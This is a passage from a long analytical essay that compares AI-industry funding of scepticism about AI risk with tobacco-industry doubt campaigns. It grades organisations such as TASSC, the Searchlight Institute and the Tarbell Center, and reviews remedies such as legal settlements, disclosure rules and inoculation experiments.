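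The second objection is that AI executives do not behave like tobacco executives. In the Frank Statement to smokers, tobacco companies said they believed their products were not injurious. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that fast progress in AI could make things go "very wrong very quickly", Salon reports. Salon also quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, whom it mistakenly places at OpenAI, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Critics such as Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, see a commercial advantage in such warnings. Even if they are right, exaggerating a danger differs from denying it, as the tobacco companies did.

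The objection rules out a close match with the tobacco companies of 1954, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. It applies less to the investors behind Leading the Future, and it does not rule out the comparison with climate. A company can admit that a risk is real and still fight the rules meant to reduce it, as OpenAI did when it opposed SB 1047. Baum had already suggested that AI companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as some polluters advertise their care for the environment. They might also praise their own safety work while casting doubt on their rivals'.

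ExxonMobil's advertisements were more reassuring than its scientists' research. Outsiders have not shown a similar gap at OpenAI and Anthropic between what the companies tell the public about the dangers of AI and what their researchers believe.

### The missing archive

A gap between what AI companies believe privately and what they say publicly would be hard to find without internal documents, because the available funding records and journalists' accounts rarely show what a funder believed about the risk. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) argues that companies have often lied to sell products and that there is much to suggest AI companies are "knowingly" misleading people. That history is a good reason to look for similar conduct, but evidence about tobacco executives cannot establish what AI executives know.

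The lack of internal documents does not rule out a similar strategy by AI companies. The first study of the tobacco industry's internal papers came 41 years after the Frank Statement. Anyone looking for such papers in the 1960s would have found almost none, although tobacco companies were already working together to deny the evidence that smoking was harmful.

The AI industry may also leave fewer written records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. An engineer who follows this advice might tell a manager about a fault in person instead of sending an email that historians could later study. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues want the law to require AI developers to document risks as they find them.

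## How can one judge whether an organisation fits the pattern?

Outsiders can judge an organisation by finding out who funds it and who gains from its advice, then comparing how it treats evidence for and against its position. Proof that a funder paid for doubt in order to block a policy usually has to come from private documents, so most accusations lack such proof. The same questions apply to organisations that warn about a risk and those that play it down.

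The strength of the evidence varies across three accused organisations. It fully proves the case against The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which Philip Morris created. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, reportedly had an undisclosed interest on its board. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism names its donors, but one article by a reporter it paid initially did not mention a relevant donor.

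### Eight questions and four grades

The questions begin with what anyone can look up and end with what often takes a lawsuit or a whistleblower to uncover.

1. Who would gain from what the organisation recommends?
2. What share of its budget comes from them, and since when?
3. What does it disclose about this, and where would its audience see it?
4. Who commissioned the work, and could the funder change or stop it?
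5. Does the organisation answer the best evidence against its position?
6. Does it demand the same proof of claims that suit its funder as of claims that don't?
7. Has it ever opposed the funder on something that mattered to the funder?
8. Do letters, plans or testimony show why the funder paid?

A financial interest is a reason to investigate an organisation further, but doesn't prove that it fits the pattern. The share of the budget that a funder provides shows how much the organisation would lose by displeasing that funder. The Adam Smith Institute, which said that tobacco firms provided 3 per cent of its money, could have managed without them. But a small share of a large budget can still pay for all the work on one subject. Dates also matter, because a group that held its position for years before its first grant may have attracted the money by holding that position.

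A funder that can stop publication has more power than one that only picks the topic. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, describe gambling companies that made scientists sign away their right to publish. They also report that when Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats went badly for the company, it told the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish the work.

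Uneven standards of proof are especially useful evidence because readers can find them in published work. Legg and colleagues quote Egilman and Billings on how companies defend products that may cause cancer. When human studies show harm but animal studies do not, companies say that proof requires animal studies. When animal studies show harm but human studies are incomplete, companies say that regulators need human evidence. Either demand might be reasonable alone, but a company that makes both can reject almost any result.

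An organisation's opposition to a funder is evidence of independence only if it harms the funder's interests. A think tank with tobacco money that makes minor criticisms of cigarette companies' conduct but fights every tobacco tax has not meaningfully opposed them.

The answers lead to one of four grades:

- "Has an interest": a funder or director would gain from the recommendation, and the audience can easily find this out.
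- "Undisclosed interest": the organisation did not tell its audience about the interest when it mattered.
- "Consistent with the pattern": the organisation also treats evidence unevenly, gives the funder control or never opposes it, but shared belief could still explain this.
- "Documented": private papers, testimony or a court's findings show that the funder paid for the argument in order to get the policy.

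An organisation can reach the third grade without hiding anything. Philip Morris International openly financed the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* found that its conduct resembled earlier tobacco campaigns. Each grade describes the evidence about a particular campaign, so one organisation may deserve different grades on different subjects, and a high grade does not mean that the organisation's claims are false.

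### Using the lists of tactics

Two lists help with the questions about conduct. Goldberg and Vandenberg list 28 tactics. Legg and colleagues reviewed 68 publications about eight industries, including alcohol, gambling, mining and pharmaceuticals, and sorted the industries' methods into 64 detailed strategies under 19 headings. The headings cover how companies influence the way research is done, its interpretation, its reach, its use by policymakers and the public's trust in industry.

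Legg and colleagues found examples of tobacco companies using strategies under all 19 headings, and of gambling companies under ten. They warn that a gap in their table means only that they did not identify an example, so the lower count doesn't show that gambling companies behave better. Researchers also have far more internal documents from tobacco companies than from other industries.

Many of the listed tactics also occur in honest work. For some of them, the table gives an ordinary use and a version that would be stronger evidence of politicised scepticism.

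| Tactic | In honest work | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising a study's design | Reviewers do this routinely | Only unwelcome studies receive the criticism |
| Recruiting respected people | Most charities want well-known supporters | They are paid and do not tell their audience |
| Studying other causes | Most diseases have several | The funder chose the topic to draw attention from its product |
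| Reanalysing someone's data | It can expose real errors | The analyst changes the method until the harm disappears |
| Warning of overregulation | Many people sincerely believe it | The warning appears only when rules affect the funder |
| Training or paying journalists | Fellowships exist on many subjects | The funder steers or approves the stories |
| Withholding results | A serious error can justify it | The funder blocks results because they are unwelcome |

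Honest reanalysis can be hard to tell apart from reanalysis done to serve an industry. An independent study had linked beryllium, a metal used in making weapons, to lung cancer. According to a book that Legg and colleagues quote, scientists at a firm working for the industry changed some of the assumptions, and the increase in cancer was "no longer statistically significant". An honest statistician might have made one of those changes, so other researchers would have to judge whether the new assumptions were better or just suited the industry.

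Counting tactics can mislead, because an honest health charity could use four of the five tactics that Goldberg and Vandenberg found in all their cases. It could criticise a weak study, recruit a famous doctor, exaggerate in a press release and lobby for a law. An honest organisation would not use the fifth, misrepresenting data. Goldberg and Vandenberg expect these five tactics to provide the most convincing evidence in new cases, but they caution against treating their absence as a failure to make the case. An organisation that uses none of them may therefore still fit the pattern.

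### What funding ratings measure

Several projects rate or track think tanks' funding. Transparify awarded think tanks up to five stars based on how much they published about their donors and the size of the gifts. Who Funds You? grades British think tanks from A to E on similar information. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, created the Think Tank Funding Tracker. The institute said one reason was that think tank staff do not commonly disclose potential conflicts of interest when they testify to Congress, and that journalists seldom mention them.

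The tracker concentrates on money from foreign governments, the US government and defence contractors. A gift from a private investor in AI chips would normally fall outside these categories, so not finding one in the tracker is little evidence that an organisation received none.

These projects cover much of the question about disclosure and part of the one about budgets, but they do not measure independence. A think tank that took all its money from one cigarette company could earn top marks by publishing the company's name and the amounts. One with thousands of small anonymous donors might get a poor rating even though no single donor could influence it.

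The Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown* describes a case in which the donor was known. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, considered urging the US government to impose specific penalties on Saudi Arabia, but its published statement recommended only "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. One of the think tank's top donors was the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. The Human Rights Foundation adds "coincidentally or not", and the caution is right, since editors soften statements for many reasons. Readers who know the donor can ask whether it influenced the wording, but they would need the drafts and the emails about them to find out.

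### Can a layperson judge a dispute between experts?

Most readers lack the expertise to judge whether an organisation has answered the best opposing evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five things a layperson can look at when two experts disagree: the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their past record.

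Goldman was wary of judging a claim by how many people agree with it. If a guru's followers would repeat his opinion whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no evidence for it. The conservative influencers who attacked a chip export bill with the same typing error therefore provide about as much evidence as whoever wrote the text they copied. A good track record is more helpful because a layperson can often check it. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day. Readers can check climate forecasts from the 1980s this way, but not yet predictions of an AI catastrophe, so in the AI debate they have to rely more on the other four.

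Some philosophers have tried to say when dissent does more harm than good. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), proposed that dissent from a scientific hypothesis damages the pursuit of knowledge when four conditions hold together:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenting research breaks the field's established standards
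- the dissenters reduce the risk to producers at the expense of the public
- these two risks fall largely on different people

A standard of proof can shift the risk of regulatory mistakes from producers to the public, as the tobacco industry's "sound science" campaigns show. A stricter standard makes regulators less likely to restrict a safe product but more likely to allow a dangerous one. According to Legg and colleagues, the industry wanted people to disregard any study that did not show at least a doubling of risk. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20 per cent and of heart disease by about 30 per cent, so even a perfectly accurate study would have failed this test. The rule would have protected cigarette companies from mistaken regulation while leaving non-smokers exposed to these diseases.

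Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to this whole approach in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. Motives are hard to establish, and someone with bad motives can still make a correct objection. Scientists disagree about their own standards, and good dissenters sometimes break them. Deciding which consequences are severe, and for whom, depends partly on values. Trying to discredit bad dissent may also frighten honest critics into silence. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather work on public trust in scientists and openly discuss the values involved in a policy.

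Their objections are especially strong in the case of AI. Anyone who believes that AI could cause human extinction will think every sceptic meets the condition about severe consequences. The condition about established standards is almost impossible to apply, because researchers have no agreed method for estimating the risk. Biddle and Leuschner's proposal works much better for second-hand smoke, where epidemiologists agreed on methods and the industry tried to replace them.

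But readers can ask who paid for someone's dissent without deciding whether it is legitimate. The four grades avoid part of the problem because they describe how strong the evidence about funding and conduct is. Judging whether an organisation treats evidence evenly still requires some knowledge of the subject.

### TASSC

TASSC fits the pattern on almost every question. Philip Morris, its main funder, stood to gain from weaker rules on second-hand smoke. The company also conceived the coalition, so it cannot have chosen to fund an existing group that already shared its views, though it may have chosen individual members who did.

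TASSC presented itself as a grassroots group, and its spokesman would not name its funder when a radio station asked. The company that funded TASSC also had considerable control over it, because the company's public relations firm planned the launch and prepared the members' messages.

The coalition also treated evidence poorly, for example by running a misleading advertisement that quoted C. Everett Koop. The wider campaign applied uneven standards of proof, since the industry demanded very strong evidence of harm, while Philip Morris had dismissed that harm in its own plan before its consultants did any research.

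TASSC's criticism of rules unrelated to tobacco is weak evidence of independence, because it did Philip Morris no harm. TASSC is graded "documented" on the final question, because the launch plan stated that the campaign should help the company.

In 1994, a careful outsider without access to Philip Morris's papers might have suspected the funding and noticed the uneven standards, but would have struggled to show that the company had created the group.

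### The Searchlight Institute

Adam Jentleson, a former senior Senate aide, founded the Searchlight Institute in 2025 to move the Democratic Party towards more popular positions. An investigation by The Lever, published in Jacobin as *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules*, found that Searchlight's incorporation papers list Simone Coxe as a director. Her multibillion-dollar fortune comes largely from her husband's investments in Nvidia. According to NVIDIA's *Tench Coxe*, he has also sat on the company's board since 1993.

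Jacobin says Searchlight defends building data centres and pushes for lighter regulation of AI. More data centres mean more demand for Nvidia's chips, so the Coxes could gain from that advice. They would have this interest even if she supported the institute for other reasons.

The question about the budget is much harder to answer. A seat on the board does not establish that Coxe gave Searchlight money. LittleSis' *Searchlight Institute*, an entry in a database of powerful people's connections, quotes an account that puts the initial budget at $10 million a year. Citing the *New York Times*, the account also names two of Searchlight's billionaire donors, the hedge fund manager Stephen Mandel and the property investor Eric Laufer. These names don't show how much of the money came from people with a stake in AI.

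According to Jacobin, Searchlight had not disclosed its association with either of the Coxes. The incorporation papers were public, but a reader of a policy paper about data centres would be unlikely to look them up. A line on Searchlight's website or in the paper would have been enough to disclose the association.

Directors can usually influence an organisation's priorities and choose who runs it, so they have more power than most donors. Coxe's position does not show that she used this power on AI policy. Evidence that she had commissioned or requested changes to a paper on data centres would make the case considerably stronger.

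Searchlight's founding purpose suggests a way to check how evenly it treats evidence. InfluenceWatch's *Searchlight Institute* repeats a Politico report that Jentleson wanted Democrats to adopt "the most effective, broadly popular positions", whichever wing of the party they came from. Most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, so if Searchlight follows public opinion on other subjects, it would need a reason to depart from it here. It may have one, because people can object to a local building project and still care more about jobs or prices when they vote. A fair comparison would check whether Searchlight demands the same quality of polling for unpopular policies that do not benefit Nvidia.

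Nvidia has campaigned against limits on chip exports, so Searchlight's position on those limits is a test of whether it opposes the company on issues that matter. Arguing for strict limits would be evidence that it does. Silence would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a small institute cannot cover everything.

Searchlight's critics also had political reasons to dislike it. When it launched, Lehmann (2025) attacked it as an example of careerism among congressional staff in *The Latest New Democratic Think Tank Is a Dead End*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*. Jentleson had argued against progressive pressure groups in a newspaper article in November 2024, before the institute existed, so his general outlook did not come from Searchlight's funders. However, that article does not explain the institute's position on AI.

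According to Jacobin, Searchlight had an undisclosed interest. The answers to the questions about control, evidence and intent are not clear enough to justify a higher grade. It is not known whether Coxe's interest affected the institute's work.

### The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

The Tarbell Center trains early-career journalists, pays them a stipend of up to $70,000 and places them in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian*. It also funds individual stories and publishes Transformer, a newsletter that has investigated both the industry's Build American AI and the pro-safety Public First Action. Some critics argue that AI safety donors are using the center to buy frightening news coverage.

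The dispute became public after NBC News reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, which mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI and helps to fund Tarbell. According to Semafor, OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment, and Semafor disclosed that it too had briefly had a Tarbell fellow.

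#### Interests and money

Tarbell's donors gain influence for their views if newspapers report more on the dangers of AI. Some also have money at stake, since Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have both invested in Anthropic. Critical coverage of OpenAI might help Anthropic a little, but coverage that led to strict regulation could hurt both companies.

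Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and several others as the center's funders. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a hostile newsletter article, says that Coefficient Giving supplied most of Tarbell's money as of 2025. If so, Tarbell depended heavily on one donor. Some of these donors have supported Tarbell since its early years, so outsiders can't compare its work before and after their money arrived.

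The Future of Life Institute's contribution seems much smaller. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a grant of $150,000, while Tarbell was trying to raise an additional $6.4 million for 2026. The grant was for Tarbell's awards to established journalists, not for the fellowship that paid the NBC reporter. NBC should still have disclosed the grant, because a donor to the reporter's employer appeared in the story.

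Tarbell is otherwise fairly open. Stories it funds disclose this in a line at the end naming the Tarbell Center, though The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, another hostile article, complains that readers scroll past it. The line doesn't name Tarbell's donors, but anyone who looks up Tarbell can find the main ones.

#### Control and selection

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that a "strict firewall" separated its funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directed coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's publisher said that the newsrooms' own editors guided the fellows. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. All of these sources have reasons to defend the programme, but Tarbell could not have dictated a story at NBC without an editor there cooperating.

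Amuse on X makes a better argument: a funder with "selection power", meaning control over who gets paid to write, need not tell writers what to say. The same selection effect helps explain why the academics whom tobacco companies favoured agreed with them, so it deserves the same attention when the donors are worried about AI. Tarbell replies that it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

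Tarbell's fundraising appeal gives the critics some support. The Tarbell Center wrote there that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might pose risks to the whole of society. It listed journalists' scepticism about this as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, and attributed the scepticism mainly to how few journalists had engaged deeply with the evidence. A selector who believes that could, in good faith, mistake a well-informed sceptic for someone who does not understand AI.

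An outside panel limits this danger for the grants. The judges listed by Creative Writing News include the technology journalists Casey Newton and Timothy B. Lee and an editor at the *Wall Street Journal*, but also Transformer's own editor. Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* asks for reporting on "current & future harms" from advanced models, on AI companies' inner workings and on lobbying. A reporter with a story about a useful medical application would have less reason to apply.

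The Amuse on X article says that its author applied for a Tarbell grant to test the selection, and that a refusal, which he expected, would show that Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. One refusal would show very little, because grant programmes turn down many applicants for ordinary reasons. A better test would compare large numbers of accepted and rejected applications of similar quality.

#### Evidence and opposition

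The two questions about evidence are hard to answer for an organisation whose journalists work for many editors. Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 donation, wrote on the Tarbell Center's appeal page that its journalists read his papers before interviewing him and asked critical questions about the limits of the work. His account is mildly encouraging, but he is a supporter. Comparing fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same newspaper would show whether the fellows quote sceptics less often or accept alarming claims on weaker evidence.

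There is better evidence that Tarbell's journalists sometimes displease their donors' side. Semafor found that fellows had produced some work favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer also criticised Public First Action, a group whose aims many of Tarbell's donors share, for secrecy about its own donors. The article did not criticise Coefficient Giving itself.

In September 2026 Tarbell also returned $28,650 that it had raised through the donation site Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. The sum was small, however, and the dispute did not concern news coverage.

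No published letter or plan described by either side shows a donor ordering or changing a story. Tarbell's donors clearly want more reporting on the dangers of AI, and Tarbell says so in its appeals, which is different from hiding a commercial purpose behind a newspaper article. Tarbell's interest is therefore mostly disclosed, while the interest behind the NBC story was not disclosed until the correction. It is still unclear whether Tarbell's selection process shuts out qualified sceptics.

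## What has limited the practice?

Lawsuits have limited the tobacco industry's funding of doubt more than any other remedy, but they took effect more than 40 years after the campaign began. They closed three industry bodies and opened the companies' files, but the companies then paid for research in other ways. Disclosing a funder or warning readers in advance works in some experiments and fails in others. The proposals for AI are mostly about transparency, but the main bill in the US Congress would reveal far more about who pays for election advertising than about who funds think tanks.

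### The 1998 settlement

On 23 November 1998 the four largest US cigarette makers settled with 46 states, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). Several of the states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The 1998 *Master Settlement Agreement* dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the industry. It also forbade the companies to recreate the council "or its function in any form".

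The companies could still form new trade associations, but only under conditions that made secret joint campaigns harder. An association's officers and lawyers could not also work for a member company, and each association had to keep minutes of its board meetings for at least five years. The companies also promised not to agree among themselves to suppress research on smoking and health.

The settlement also restricted the use of front groups. The companies could not oppose certain listed state laws meant to reduce smoking by minors, or get a third party to oppose them. But they could still fight tobacco taxes, challenge laws in court and oppose any bill that combined the listed measures with others. The states could obtain these promises because they were suing the companies. A legislature could not order a company to stop opposing a bill, because the US Constitution protects the right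 to petition the government.

Another clause banned material misrepresentations about the health effects of tobacco, but it did not limit the companies' free-speech rights or the positions they could take before a court, legislature or regulator. It would not have stopped them from sharing accurate studies selectively.

The tobacco companies had to keep the documents from the lawsuits online until June 2010, and the 2006 fraud ruling extended their duty to disclose. They could still withhold papers they claimed were legally privileged. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* notes that the withheld papers included drafts of presentations to a scientific committee on less harmful tobacco products.

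Philip Morris continued to fund outside scientists through its own research programme. Hedley (2004) objected in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* after two posters at a scientific meeting that October acknowledged the programme's support. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the 2006 ruling banned US companies from rebuilding any of the three dissolved bodies. Yet tobacco companies have since tried again to recruit doctors and sponsor medical conferences, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. They now have newer nicotine products to promote, and they do much of this work under their own names.

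### The corrective statements

In 2006 Judge Kessler also ordered the companies to publish statements on five subjects they had misled the public about, including addiction and second-hand smoke. The first appeared in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement. The companies had to buy full pages in at least 50 newspapers and run prime-time television spots five times a week for a year, according to *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements*.

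For 16 years, cigarette companies fought a court order to put up signs in shops with corrective statements. The US Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* describes the agreement that ended the dispute. The agreement covered about 200,000 shops, where the signs stayed up from October 2023 to June 2025, according to US Tobacco Atlas' *Advances in Tobacco Control*.

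The original wording of the court-ordered statement on the dangers of smoking would have told readers that the tobacco companies "deliberately deceived the American public". The companies successfully appealed against key parts of that wording. Readers therefore learned that a court had ordered the statement, but they learned less about the industry's past deception. Knowing more about it might have made them warier of the industry's next campaign.

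The advertisements also missed many people. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) found that 40.6 per cent of adults and about half of smokers recalled seeing them in early 2018. An earlier government campaign had reached almost 80 per cent of smokers in three months.

In a survey the following year, 66 per cent of smokers who had seen several of the messages were seriously considering quitting, compared with 53 per cent of those who had seen none (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020, *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*). Attempts to quit did not differ significantly. Smokers who already wanted to quit may have noticed the messages more, so the messages may not have caused even the difference in intentions. Quitting is also an imperfect measure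 of the order's success, because the order was meant to prevent further fraud.

### Keeping the industry away from policymakers

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their public health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. The article's guidelines advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to be open about those meetings and to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so the article does not bind the country.

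Britain's experience supports the advice on voluntary agreements. The country's first such agreement, in 1972, called for "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as "leave a long stub". Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991 and covered just 6 per cent of the pack.

Britain now applies Article 5.3 more fully than most countries, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, but even there the tobacco industry increasingly works through front groups and other third parties. It also approaches officials outside the health ministry, who often know little about Article 5.3. Industry interference has recently increased in Britain and worldwide, though this finding relies partly on an index from a group that campaigns for tobacco control. The effect of Article 5.3 itself is hard to measure because governments that apply it strictly probably have other strong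 tobacco policies too.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* argues that the same rule should cover any industry whose profits a policy could affect. Companies would take no part in developing the policy, though officials could consult them about how to carry it out. This would be hard to apply to AI because regulators need information that only the developers have. The guidelines also assume an "irreconcilable" conflict with a lethal product, whereas many uses of AI are beneficial. A public record of meetings would be easier to adopt and would still show who tried to influence a policy.

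### Journals that refuse tobacco money

Some universities refuse tobacco funding, and some scientific societies exclude the industry from their conferences. *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering tobacco-funded research in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several of its sister journals followed in 2013. Most journals still rely on peer review and authors' declarations of interest.

The usual objection to a ban is that it means judging a study by its funder instead of its methods. The *BMJ* itself once took this view. In 2003 it published a study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat that found no significant link between second-hand smoke and deaths in California. The Center for Indoor Air Research had partly funded it. The editor, Richard Smith, defended publication and argued that a ban would be against science. Critics replied that the study could not reliably distinguish people who had been exposed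 to second-hand smoke from those who had not.

Peer reviewers can catch a flaw like that. They can't see studies that a company chose not to publish, and they have no reason to reject sound research into another cause of the same disease. A ban on industry-funded work deals with both problems, but it also excludes good work and gives authors a reason to hide their funding. Hedley's society knew about the two posters only because their authors had acknowledged the money. A ban would exclude much more good work in AI, where about half of the professors in the *Grey Hoodie* study had direct company funding.

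The same article on conflicts of interest recommends taxing the industry to pay for research and having an independent body award the grants. Companies would then be unable to choose the researchers or pressure them directly. The article also recommends a public database of authors' and editors' interests.

### Does disclosure help readers?

Readers sometimes heavily discount research funded by companies. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of trials of fictional drugs. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. Company funding led the doctors to discount well-designed trials as well as poorly designed ones.

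In other settings disclosure makes little difference. Leslie John and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, published in 2019, in which only some peer reviewers saw the authors' declared interests. Reviewers' quality ratings were much the same either way.

Disclosure can even make people's judgements less accurate. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little, and their guesses were less accurate than when the incentive was not disclosed.

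Judging a jar of coins is very different from judging a policy paper, where readers can compare several sources. People deciding whether to support an organisation may also use information about its funding differently. Two members of OpenAI's child-safety coalition in California resigned once they learned who was funding it.

### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have also tested whether telling people about a misleading message beforehand helps them resist it, an approach they call inoculation. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tried it in 2017 with 2,167 Americans recruited online. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, then read different messages and estimated it again.

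| Message | Change in the average estimate |
|---|---|
| 97 per cent of climate scientists agree | up about 20 points |
| A petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagree | down about 9 points |
| The 97 per cent figure, then the petition | almost none |
| The figure and a general warning, then the petition | up about 6.5 points |
| The figure and a detailed warning, then the petition | up about 13 points |

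The general warning mentioned that some groups try to mislead people about how much scientists agree. The detailed warning also explained what was wrong with this petition, including that fewer than 1 per cent of its signatories had a background in climate science. The detailed version preserved about two thirds of the benefit of the accurate figure.

John Cook and colleagues ran two experiments the same year. The second, with about 400 people, tested a warning that explained how tobacco advertisements had used fake experts, without mentioning climate change. The warning removed the effect of a similar climate petition on people's estimates of scientific agreement, which suggests that knowing about the tactic can help people recognise it in a new dispute.

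The protection seems to fade without reminders. In a follow-up to the van der Linden study, it survived for a week. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied people who had played an online game about misinformation. The benefit lasted about three months when researchers tested the players regularly, but without regular tests it was no longer significant after two months. In a 2023 reanalysis, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham concluded that such games made players more suspicious of all news instead of better at telling true from false.

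### Proposals for AI

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) recommends advance warnings for AI too. These suit plainly false claims, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement that nobody was trying to build AI with general abilities, when Baum's institute had counted 45 projects trying to do so. Most disputes about AI risk don't involve claims that are so clearly false, and when experts disagree, a warning against one side's "misinformation" is an argument for the other side.

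Baum considers legal penalties poorly suited to misinformation about superintelligence, because cases take years and courts could not establish the truth about a future technology. He puts more hope in damaging the reputations of those who spread it. In one experiment he cites, state legislators who received letters about the political cost of being caught by fact-checkers made significantly fewer false statements. One message he suggests spreading, "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", comes close to a personal attack. He warns that such criticism can damage relationships and make the critic look like an opponent of free speech.

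His other suggestion, pressure from employees, has since had some effect. When Greg Brockman backed out of giving more to Leading the Future, he told OpenAI staff that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Yet the super PAC's other backers can keep funding it without him. Sledge reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to the public backlash.

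The AI Accountability Lab wants people who help make AI rules and researchers who publish on AI's effects on society to declare conflicts of interest. It also recommends independent audits, investigative journalism and public campaigns. Birhane and colleagues concede that similar efforts against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often fallen short. Declarations would have helped readers of the 2024 statement on evidence-based AI policy, which left out several authors' company positions.

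Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that outside groups spend independently of candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the states to ratify a constitutional amendment. Keeping outside groups independent of candidates is a sensible aim, but it has little to do with industry-funded scepticism.

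A disclosure requirement has the best chance of becoming law. *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2026) describes a bill that would make outside groups name their top funders in political advertisements, including online ones that attack a candidate without telling people how to vote. In May the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill would probably not cover an influencer's post about beating China that mentioned no candidate, or a think tank's paper on the cost of regulation.

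California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. The records companies produce under the law could eventually help outsiders compare what a company knew with what it said in public, but they will not show which policy groups it funds.

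### Free speech and donor privacy

Disclosure can expose donors to retaliation, as the NAACP argued in the 1950s. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed unlimited independent spending by companies but upheld disclosure rules eight to one, as the Brennan Center notes. Clarence Thomas, who dissented on disclosure, wrote that opponents of California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage had used public records to map the homes and workplaces of donors who supported it, and that some supporters had received death threats. An engineer at an AI company who gives to a group that wants stricter regulation might also have good reason to stay anonymous.

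Disclosure rules can burden small organisations more than large ones, which have lawyers to handle the paperwork. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics showed how a legitimate question about funding can turn into an expensive demand for a group's private communications. Disclosure can also make public debate worse if people dismiss an argument as soon as they learn who paid for it, as the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment partly did.

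These are good reasons to exempt small donors and people who can show a real risk of harassment. They are much weaker reasons to exempt a company or billionaire giving millions of dollars to influence an election. The DISCLOSE Act would let an organisation pay for its election work from a separate fund and name only that fund's donors, which would protect people who gave for other purposes. But a company could anonymously pay the organisation's ordinary costs and free other money for elections. Anthropic's condition on its gifts to Public First Action has the same weakness. The Act would apply the same rules to Public First Action, which Transformer criticised for keeping its donors anonymous, as to the industry's campaign groups.
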